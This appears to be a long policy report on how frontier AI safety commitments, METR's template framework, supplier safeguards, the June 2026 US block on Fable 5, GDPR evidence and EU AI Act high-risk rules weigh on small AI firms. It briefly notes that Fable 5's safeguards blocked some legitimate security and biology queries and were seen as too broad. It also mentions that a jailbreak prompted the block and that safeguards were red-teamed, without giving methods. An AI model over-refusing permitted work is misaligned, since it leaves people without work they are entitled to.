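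The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages are consistent only with a score of 50.0%, so the 36.7% is probably an error.

The early signatories included a smaller company, Inflection AI, which signed in July and scored 36.7%. The other July signatories averaged 74.4%. The September group included IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe, none of which scored above 53.3%. One of the largest companies in the world had the lowest score of all.

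The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. Anthropic and OpenAI, both far younger than Amazon and Microsoft, scored highest.

Among the ten companies outside the Forum, scores differ only slightly by size. The four startups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) average about 38%, and the six established companies about 42%. With so few companies, a change on one or two indicators could close that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business already fitted the commitments better. They also note that some commitments make little sense for some signatories, such as strong protection of model weights for companies that mostly do not develop models.

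Size may still matter in a way these scores cannot isolate. The researchers gave no credit for work a company did privately, although only one of the eight commitments is a promise to report publicly. Writing up the work is a fixed cost, and a large company has staff whose job is to publish such material. A startup may do the testing and never write it up, which would lower its score here and leave it without a framework on METR's list.

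### A cheaper framework for companies behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is meant to reduce that cost. METR offers this fill-in-the-blanks draft as an illustration, not a recommendation. The developer runs a few cheap checks on its most advanced models and adopts the expensive measures only if a model fails a check.

There are three checks:

- *General benchmarks.* The model must score below a set level on every one of several standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One high score is enough to fail.
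- *Hazard benchmarks.* The model must score well below human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- *Biological data.* The developer must not have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR left the pass marks blank, but for most tests it gave the scores of well-known models as reference points. The developer is supposed to set its own marks conservatively below those scores.

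| Check | Test | Reference scores in METR's template |
|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3% |
| General | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4o 39.0%, o1-mini 7.6% |
| General | MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4o 76.6% |
| General | HumanEval (short programming tasks) | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Hazard | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | GPT-4o 57.4%, human expert 79% |
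| Hazard | BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | GPT-4o 20%, average expert 38.4% |
| Hazard | Cybench (hacking exercises) | None given |
| Hazard | LiveCodeBench (programming, for AI research) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

A developer that passes all three may treat building and releasing its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. It must still publish its scores with each release, estimate how much more training compute would push the model past the threshold, and discuss both with an outside auditor every three to six months. A company with a few engineers could do this, though it would have to pay the auditor.

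The biological check in METR's test takes the least work, since a developer already knows what data it used. A five-person startup that trains a model on protein sequences fails it, however weak the model is at everything else. The Seoul commitments would not apply to that startup even if it signed, because its model is not general-purpose, so METR's test covers more than the commitments on this one risk.

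Failing any check triggers the full measures. The developer must then test what its model could do in the hands of a determined attacker, which can mean fine-tuning it for harmful tasks and connecting it to tools. It repeats these tests at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested this way. An outside organisation reviews the results, and a separate annual audit checks that the company follows its own policy. If the model could help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must protect the weights against most criminal hackers and insiders. If it could automate AI research, the developer must protect them against state hacking teams, which few small companies could manage.

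### Does a modest new model still pass?

Mistral's Large 4, a recent model from one of the smaller signatories, clearly fails the template's test. Mistral reports that it solved 37 of the 40 exercises in Cybench (93%). No model of early 2024 came close to that, so the score exceeds any limit a developer could honestly write in the blank. This is the right result, because Large 4 has a trillion parameters and Mistral itself describes it as one of the strongest models in the world for cybersecurity. Zhipu's models are no better suited to the template. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* reports that the model, which has 744 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both companies are small beside Google, but their models are capable enough that the full measures should apply to them.

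The template is meant for modest models, but its reference scores all come from 2024 models and are out of date for that purpose. Bommasani and colleagues counted Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025, although it has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Large 4. That puts it past the frontier of early 2024, and anyone can download it. A small company that fine-tunes it on legal contracts would therefore start above the pass mark, even though the company had done nothing dangerous.

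A company that trains its own model from scratch, say for one African language, has a better chance. Small models store fewer facts, which is partly why o1-mini scored so far below GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But the model has to stay below the mark on every test, and small models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming. A decent coding assistant would also probably exceed 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming skill. This is an inference from older models, not a test result, but with marks based on 2024 scores, most useful new models would probably fail at least one check.

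The less demanding route into the Seoul commitments would then be unavailable to many of the companies METR designed it for. A ten-person company that fine-tunes models would face outside reviews, yearly audits and evaluations every six months for a model far behind the leading ones.

One remedy is to update the general benchmarks. METR gives early 2024 only as an example, and the template has a process for changing them, with public notice and a log of changes. Raising them each year would fit the Seoul definition of frontier AI, which shifts as the most advanced models improve.

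The hazard benchmarks should not move in the same way. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2026 as it would have been in 2024, whatever newer models can do. This is no longer a remote worry for models behind the frontier. As METR notes, OpenAI had already judged that models of its deep research generation, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A modest model that reaches that level a year or two later would still need safeguards, even though it would be well behind the leaders. But the programming test needs replacing because it catches ordinary coding tools. METR suggests harder tests of machine-learning engineering, which would work better.

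Even under the full measures, the template lets a small developer skip a hazard evaluation where there is already strong reason to think the model lacks the ability being tested. The developer can sometimes show this by comparing its model with one that has already been evaluated. For example, a company whose model scores below a well-studied open-weight model on general tests could rely partly on the open-weight model's published results. This would only work if larger developers and government institutes publish their evaluations in enough detail for others to use.

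## Companies that build on other firms' models

A downstream developer has no use for METR's template because it doesn't train a model whose scores it could publish. Most startups are in a similar position. Engine states in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that most of them license a large company's model or use an open one, then fine-tune it and build a product on it. Engine is an American group that lobbies for startups, but British evidence on small AI companies also supports this. Under the EU AI Act, however, a startup that changes a model heavily enough becomes a regulated provider.

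### What these developers mean by safety

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on pre-trained models, which someone else has already trained for general tasks. They interviewed 16 developers for about an hour each, five from small organisations and seven from large ones, and surveyed another 86. They also took 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and sorted them by type of failure.

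The interviewees described their worries in their own words, and the researchers used the answers to write the survey and classify the incidents.

| Worry | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey respondents who called it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |
| Unreliable models | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 87% | 2% |
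| Unsafe content in fine-tuning data | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |

The shares of incidents add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. Failures involving private data rarely appear, probably because the database collects what users and journalists notice.

These firms' concerns relate to their customers. One interviewee, who built AI products for banks, masked customers' details before sending the data to the model. Another made speech recognition for children in rural areas and worked with local organisations to collect speech in more accents.

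Pandemic agents and models that escape control don't appear in the table, partly because the interviewers redirected interviewees who brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans. The study therefore can't show how many downstream developers worry about loss of control, which was half the agenda at the Bletchley summit.

Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for safety. Some only picked a few questions at random and checked that the answers were harmless, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. The share of survey respondents who never tested, or tested only when necessary, was 27% for misuse and 16% for the model's own behaviour.

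Only five interviewees mentioned studying information about a model's weaknesses before choosing it, and eight relied on the companies supplying their models and tools to have followed safe practice. For those eight, the safety of the product depends partly on a larger company's conduct. The Seoul commitments are promises about that conduct, so a downstream developer can benefit from them without signing them.

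Among survey respondents, 83% agreed that they lacked staff for safety work, 79% that policies were hard to interpret, and 74% that they lacked money and time. About 84% complained of poor documentation for the models and datasets they used. An interviewee at a small company said it did not have a big budget. One small team protected its data by agreeing verbally to keep devices holding sensitive files in the office.

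### What safety work costs a startup

Gao and colleagues do not split the survey percentages by company size, so they can't show whether small firms struggle more than large ones. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that small firms do in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's broad term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

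More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave such work lower priority than developing and releasing products. Startups found it even harder to get organisational support, because they were struggling to survive and often had no dedicated team. Deng and colleagues cite six studies for this comparison, so it is less certain than their finding about companies in general. The explanation is plausible, though. Several of the small companies interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) wanted tools to explain their models' decisions but found them too expensive to develop, and hiring outside experts also cost too much.

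The review also describes how employees win support for this work. Many point to a law that applies to the company or soon will, an argument that works best in firms with legal and compliance departments. Others point to customers who ask for it. An engineer at a ten-person company can seldom use the legal argument, and a summit pledge that binds only the model's supplier does not help much either. A customer who refuses to buy without evidence of testing would probably help.

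The best figures on what AI startups have given up to follow ethical principles date from early 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups around the world for *Ethical AI Development* (2022), but only 6% of those they contacted replied. Of the 160 firms in their main analysis, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 37 firms had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed an employee.

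These are sacrifices for firms that averaged 36 employees. But Bessen and colleagues did not ask how much money was involved, and they warn that some of the losses might have happened anyway. Dropping a dataset can have no effect or delay a product by months. The low response rate could also bias the results if startups with principles were more willing to answer a survey about ethics. The researchers corrected for differences in age and location, but could not correct for that.

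Firms that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and firms with experience of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, were about 24 points more likely. Large companies may pass their norms on to small partners, or they may prefer partners that already have principles. If the first explanation is right, small firms were adopting large firms' rules through business relationships well before governments negotiated any frontier agreement.

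These studies don't show what small developers think of the Seoul commitments. Gao and colleagues asked about choosing, testing and running models, and the "policies" their respondents found hard to interpret include employers' internal rules as well as laws. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review had participants from Asia, so startups in South Korea and India, both summit hosts, are almost absent. The most direct evidence on attitudes is still what founders told journalists in 2023. The studies do suggest that a developer who takes safety seriously, but lacks staff and can't find out how a model performs on the task at hand, will probably see a document about pandemic agents as someone else's concern.

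### How a supplier's safety rules reach its customers

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that a standard designed around the largest models also affects the startups that build on them, but it gives no figures and does not explain how. Most of the article is about rules on how AI is used, which bind startups directly. State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. Colorado replaced its broad duty of care with lighter rules on notice and disclosure before the duty took effect.

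Engine's point about frontier models is nevertheless right, and suppliers' terms of sale show why. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 on unusually strict terms, which make it a good example.

The first restriction was on what customers could ask. Anthropic's safeguards could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in under 5% of sessions. The rate could vary widely between customers. The ten-person hiring firm might never notice the block, while a startup that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses could run into it throughout the day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad.

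Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A small company that sells software to lawyers or hospitals may have promised its clients that no supplier will store their documents. It would then have to renegotiate with every client or stay on an older model. In September, Anthropic announced safeguards for business customers that it considers equivalent to keeping no data, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This suggests the earlier rule was a serious obstacle for some buyers.

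Some customers could not buy the strongest version, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic offered it only to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in its Glasswing programme, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in September. Restricting access is a sensible way to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but a small security firm outside the programme may have to compete with rivals that have a better model.

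Anthropic did not attribute any of these terms to the Seoul commitments and might have adopted them anyway. But many of the safeguards the commitments call for work by restricting customers, and small customers can rarely negotiate the restrictions.

Documentation may be the main benefit of frontier agreements for downstream developers, since leading companies have promised to report what their models can and cannot do. So far the reports have not met these developers' needs. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees complained that the public benchmarks often did not match the project's own task and field. A supplier's results on biological weapons do not help a firm judge whether the model ranks job applicants fairly.

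### The June 2026 block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026, according to DW. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department to this one company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

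The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so its reasons are known mainly from Anthropic. The company believed that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

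Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, which attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Companies had agreed at Bletchley to support this kind of testing. The testing did not prevent Anthropic's customers from losing the model overnight.

The Commerce Department later allowed access for specific trusted partners. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The public had been without it for almost 19 days.

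Small firms abroad worried more about the precedent than about the lost days. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* quoted Aryan Grover, whose startup VetoAI Technologies builds AI agents for lawyers. Grover expected Anthropic to bring the model back for Americans only, which would leave Indian teams at a disadvantage. This did not happen.

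Suvrankar Datta's group at Ashoka University was about to test Fable 5 on its own medical benchmarks but abandoned the plan and went back to Opus 4.8.

Others wanted to depend less on American suppliers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) collected reactions from Indian founders. Sridhar Vembu of the large software company Zoho urged the government to get Indian organisations to use smaller models, including open-source ones from India and China. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam AI, one of the startups that signed the New Delhi pledges, called the ban "a good instigation" for recognising the need for sovereignty. Sarvam builds its own models, so it would gain if customers agreed. In July, 235 companies signed an American open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that the worry about government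 limits was reasonable after the Fable 5 episode.

The evidence for this is a handful of quotations, and no source gives a count of the firms that changed supplier or lost sales. The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few products can have depended on it. A similar order against a model that thousands of startups had used for a year would do far more harm.

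The order may also have created work for companies it was not addressed to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A startup whose users sign up with an email address has no such controls, and building them would be a fixed compliance cost.

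### No duties of their own, but a supplier who has them

Some downstream developers say that frontier agreements are not relevant to them, and they are right that the agreements place no duties on them. Studies of practice suggest that these developers face different safety problems, namely biased output, leaked data and customers who trust the product too much.

Frontier safety agreements and the rules that follow can affect companies that build on other firms' models. How much depends mainly on how easily a company can change models. A hiring firm could go back to an older model with little loss. A startup that sells the ability to find software flaws needs the best model available, and it works in the field that suppliers and governments restrict first. Companies can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one, but they need staff to test the product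 on both, and most of Gao and colleagues' respondents lacked staff.

These firms therefore have an interest in how governments write frontier rules, though a different one from what founders described around the Bletchley summit. They need notice before a model becomes unavailable and a public explanation of why. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law, and its customers have at least as much reason to want such a process.

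According to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, the company and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are proposing a common scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. If officials adopt such a scale, it could influence when they order a model withdrawn. Startups that build on these models would have good reason to ask for a say in the scale.

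## What Europe's data protection law cost small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) placed demanding requirements on firms of every size well before any government wrote rules for frontier models. It took effect on 25 May 2018, so economists have had eight years to measure what it cost. The law requires organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU to have a legal basis for doing so, keep the data secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct or delete their data. Because it took effect on one date and barely affected some firms, such as American companies with no European customers, researchers can compare how affected and unaffected firms changed over the same period and attribute the difference to the law.

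The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law, and firms the law didn't affect are hard to find. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU. It has no minimum firm size and affected more than 20 million firms, according to slides by the economist Jiménez Hernández. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, treats the law as an extension of a 1995 directive. The studies therefore measure the cost of tightening existing rules, which is probably lower than the cost of introducing rules for the first time.

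### A quarter less data, but less than 1% on costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of monthly usage records from a large cloud-computing company. It compares about 16,300 firms that used data centres only in Europe with about 16,400 that used them only in the United States, matching trends by industry and earlier usage.

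The two groups moved in parallel until the GDPR took effect. Relative to American firms, European firms stored 13% less data in the first year afterwards and 26% less in the second, and their use of computing power fell by 15%. European firms may still have stored more data each year, but with slower growth than American firms. The results were similar for startups and for firms that used no other cloud company.

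Demirer and colleagues used these changes to estimate how much the GDPR raised the cost of data, counting security, record-keeping and the risk of fines as well as the price of storage. The average increase was 22%. It was 29% for the fifth of firms with the fewest employees and 14% for the fifth with the most.

Yet production costs rose by well under 1%, because data is a small part of what firms pay for. Data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, so a 22% rise in the price of data raised the combined cost by only about 4%. Data and computing are in turn a small part of a firm's total spending, even in software.

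| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of spending | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

A software firm that spends €1 million a year would spend about €118,000 of it on data and computing. A 5.3% rise in that part adds a little over €6,000, or 0.62% of the total. The 26% figure measures how strongly firms reacted to the law, not what it cost them. Firms could not avoid much of the increase by replacing data with computing, because they need the two together, but the increase was small to begin with.

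The 0.62% covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. Demirer and colleagues leave out fixed compliance costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which burden small firms most. They cite surveys in which the full cost of compliance ranges from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. The lower figure exceeds the yearly budget of many ten-person companies, so the "small" businesses in that survey must have been much larger than most AI startups.

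Their sample also includes only firms that were already customers of the cloud company two years before the GDPR took effect, so it excludes startups that had to comply from their first day, such as one founded in 2019.

### Profits by size of firm

Fixed costs should also show up in company accounts. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) covers 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries between 2011 and 2020. Its main analysis excludes EU companies, to avoid confusing the effects of the GDPR with those of other events in the European economy. It compares firms in industries that sell a large share of their output to European consumers with firms in industries that sell little there.

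Across all industries they found no significant effect. But technology firms with more exposure to European consumers made 2.1% less profit once the GDPR applied, while their sales did not change. Their wage bills and one-off expenses rose but their ordinary operating expenses did not, which suggests that they were paying to comply rather than losing customers. The effect was no longer detectable from 2019, which is consistent with most of the spending being one-off, though there is also less data for those years.

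Frey and Presidente conclude that smaller companies bore the main burden, but their evidence for this is weaker than for the average effect. They counted a firm as small if it was below its country's average, and put European firms back into the sample for this test. When they measured size by employees, profits fell about two percentage points more at small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms had a clear fall in profits, and when they used sales, there was no difference. The database overrepresents large, old and productive firms, and the economists urge caution about the results by size.

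Frey and Presidente's earlier estimates were much higher. *The GDPR effect* put the average fall in profits at 8%, and Tech Monitor reported a fall of 12% for small IT firms against 4.6% for large ones. The published article supports the more modest claim that small technology firms probably lost more than large ones, by an uncertain amount.

### Apps and startups that never appeared

Studies of existing firms miss those that closed or never opened. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The study did not sort developers by size, but the apps that disappeared were mostly marginal and together held about 3% of the market. The drop in new apps may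 have been a greater loss, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the total.

Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They take this as a sign that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a change in the app store itself could have produced the same pattern.

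Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that another change affected Google's app store around the time of the GDPR. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out its first large removal of outdated apps. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

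This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also roughly halved on Apple's store. Without a control group, though, nobody can say how much of that fall the law caused.

More direct evidence comes from an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Asked about the difficulties of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 36% said they did not know the rules in enough detail. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so the true effect may be larger.

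Research on investment in young companies has a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared EU ventures with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, the number of deals EU ventures closed and the money they raised fell relative to the others. The effect was strongest for ventures that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, an article in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, put the relative fall at 36%.

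Part of that gap may be money that moved from Europe to America. If an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European total falls and the American total rises, so the comparison counts the same money twice. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that investors shifted towards ventures closer to home. They also invested more often alongside others, particularly when a European investor led, which made up for some of the decline. Founders in Berlin would still have found it harder to raise money, but startups worldwide lost less investment than European startups did.

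### Why websites kept Google and Facebook

The GDPR also changed which suppliers firms chose. Most websites use outside companies to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors, and these suppliers often receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the suppliers of more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, connecting as if from France.

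One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, so they relied on timing to link the drop to the law, since three quarters of it happened within two days of the deadline. They suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they offer better products or lower legal risk.

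Most of this was temporary. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and the concentration of the market had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which was still 6% more concentrated. The recovery may be due more to weak enforcement than to the law itself, because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. If they had enforced the rules from the start, small suppliers might have lost customers for longer.

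### Exempting small firms, and what that costs

If a uniform law burdens small firms most, the obvious remedy is to exempt them. Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that "policymakers may want to provide exemptions, if they can, based on firm size". The drawback is that a firm that grows past the size limit takes on all the duties at once.

The best-known evidence comes from French labour law. Firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Many firms stayed just below that size, so the number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax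 on labour.

For a firm with 50 employees earning €40,000 each, that would be €46,000 a year, more than the fiftieth employee's salary. An owner with 49 employees and enough work for 51 therefore has a good reason to turn down some of the work.

The estimated loss to the whole economy is 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, as they do in France, and 0.9% if wages are fully flexible. Workers lost most, and small firms gained because they faced less competition from firms that would otherwise have grown. The GDP figures depend on a model of the economy, so they are less certain than the clustering of firms below 50 employees, which is easy to see in the data. Some of the clustering may also come from firms that under-report their staff rather than limit their growth.

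A size limit discourages growth more when its duties cost more relative to the size of a firm at the limit. A firm with 50 employees might spend €5 million a year, so at a limit of 50 the earlier hypothetical duty of €300,000 a year would take 6% of its budget. At the $500 million revenue limit in California and New York, the same duty would take less than 0.1% of revenue, and few companies would limit their growth to avoid it.

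Lawmakers can also keep the basic duties the same for everyone and add heavier ones for the firms that pose the most risk. India's 2023 data protection law does this with its category of "significant data fiduciaries" (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). The government can put an organisation in that category because of the volume and sensitivity of the data it handles, so hiring one more person does not in itself change a firm's duties.

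### How far the lesson applies to AI

The fixed costs carry over most directly to AI safety rules. A small AI developer that has to write a safety framework or technical documentation is in much the same position as an app developer that needed legal advice and a data protection officer. Uncertainty should carry over too, since more than a third of the German app developers did not know the details of the data protection law over a year after it took effect.

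The dependence on large suppliers seen under GDPR probably applies to AI as well, and Gao and colleagues already found it among downstream developers. If customers begin to ask for proof that a model is safe, the ten-person hiring firm has a reason to rent from OpenAI rather than from a small developer that has no proof. An exemption would not protect the small developer and might hurt it, because an exempt company has no official documents to offer. The GDPR evidence suggests that customers can move to large suppliers within days of a deadline, but that much of the shift can reverse if regulators do little.

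Regulators have fined even restaurants and jewellers under the GDPR, and a quarter of the publicly known fines were under €2,000, according to Demirer and colleagues. California's frontier law does not apply to most companies, so the GDPR's effects, such as a 26% fall in stored data across European industry, are poor evidence that the California law will crush startups. The EU's high-risk rules, which apply to makers of any size, are a much closer match to the GDPR.

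Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR's effect on profits faded within about a year, once firms had bought new systems and changed their procedures. Developers of frontier models have to pay for testing again with each new model, so the costs could last much longer for the few small companies among them.

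## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the estimates of their cost

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its high-risk rules cover the small hiring firm from the earlier examples because Annex III lists recruitment as a sensitive use, along with credit scoring and education.

Suppose the firm now has 12 employees and rents a language model for software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for employers. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the firm is a "provider" even though another company trained the model. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The employers who use the software are "deployers" and have fewer duties.

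The firm does not have to comply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for systems like this one to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. All figures for the cost of the rules are therefore forecasts, including those from surveys of startups.

### What the 12-person firm has to do

The firm first has to decide whether its product is high-risk. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only files applications by date. Its maker must still document that judgement and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants is profiling, so the hiring firm can't use it.

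Risk management then continues for as long as the product is on sale. Under the legal text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, the firm has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them through design or by informing customers. One risk is that the model marks down applicants who took years off to raise children. The firm also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who rejects everyone below 20th place without reading their applications. Before launch, it must test the software against limits it set in advance, such as a maximum gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted.

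Data governance requires the firm to train and test the system on relevant, representative data and to check that data for bias. If the firm fine-tuned its model on an employer's past hiring decisions, the whole duty applies to those records, which probably reflect the prejudices of the people who made the decisions. If it only writes instructions for a rented model, it could argue that it does no training, so the duty covers only its test data. The Act's wording is unclear on this point for products built on another company's model.

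To check for ethnic bias, the firm needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The Omnibus allows this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate and the firm restricts access, shares the data with nobody else and deletes it once it has corrected the bias.

The technical documentation describes the system's design, data, tests and risk measures in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The company that supplies the model holds some of this information and must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Since the Omnibus, it can be fined for failing to do so. This gives the hiring firm a legal claim, which the summit commitments did not. Most of the downstream developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues had complained of poor documentation.

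If a firm turns another company's finished AI system, such as a general assistant, into a high-risk product, the original company must also hand over documentation, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be used that way. A large supplier could avoid this duty by putting such a statement in its standard terms.

Logging is mostly an engineering task. The software must automatically record events as it runs. *Obligations on providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says the logs must be kept for at least six months. The hiring firm would probably log which version of the software ranked each application, and when.

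Human oversight is harder to get right. The recruiter has to be able to understand a ranking, overrule it and stop using the system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways firms could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. One is to put a person in charge of the AI, describe its output as advice that people may ignore, and claim that the product is no longer an "AI system". The hiring firm would probably lose that argument, because the legal definition includes systems that produce recommendations. But Yew and colleagues also warn that people rely too much on AI advice, so a recruiter with 400 applications may have the power to change the ranking but rarely use it.

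The quality management system is a set of written procedures for how the company works. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 required elements, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) reports that a European standard, EN 18286, now gives firms a structure to follow. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

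Conformity assessment is lighter for this firm than for many others. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. The hiring firm checks its own product and procedures, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark found on many products sold in Europe. It has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the product's purpose. Switching to a different supplier's model could well be one. Keeping a second model ready in case the first is lost is a sensible precaution after the June block on Fable 5, and a firm that does so should therefore include both models in its first assessment.

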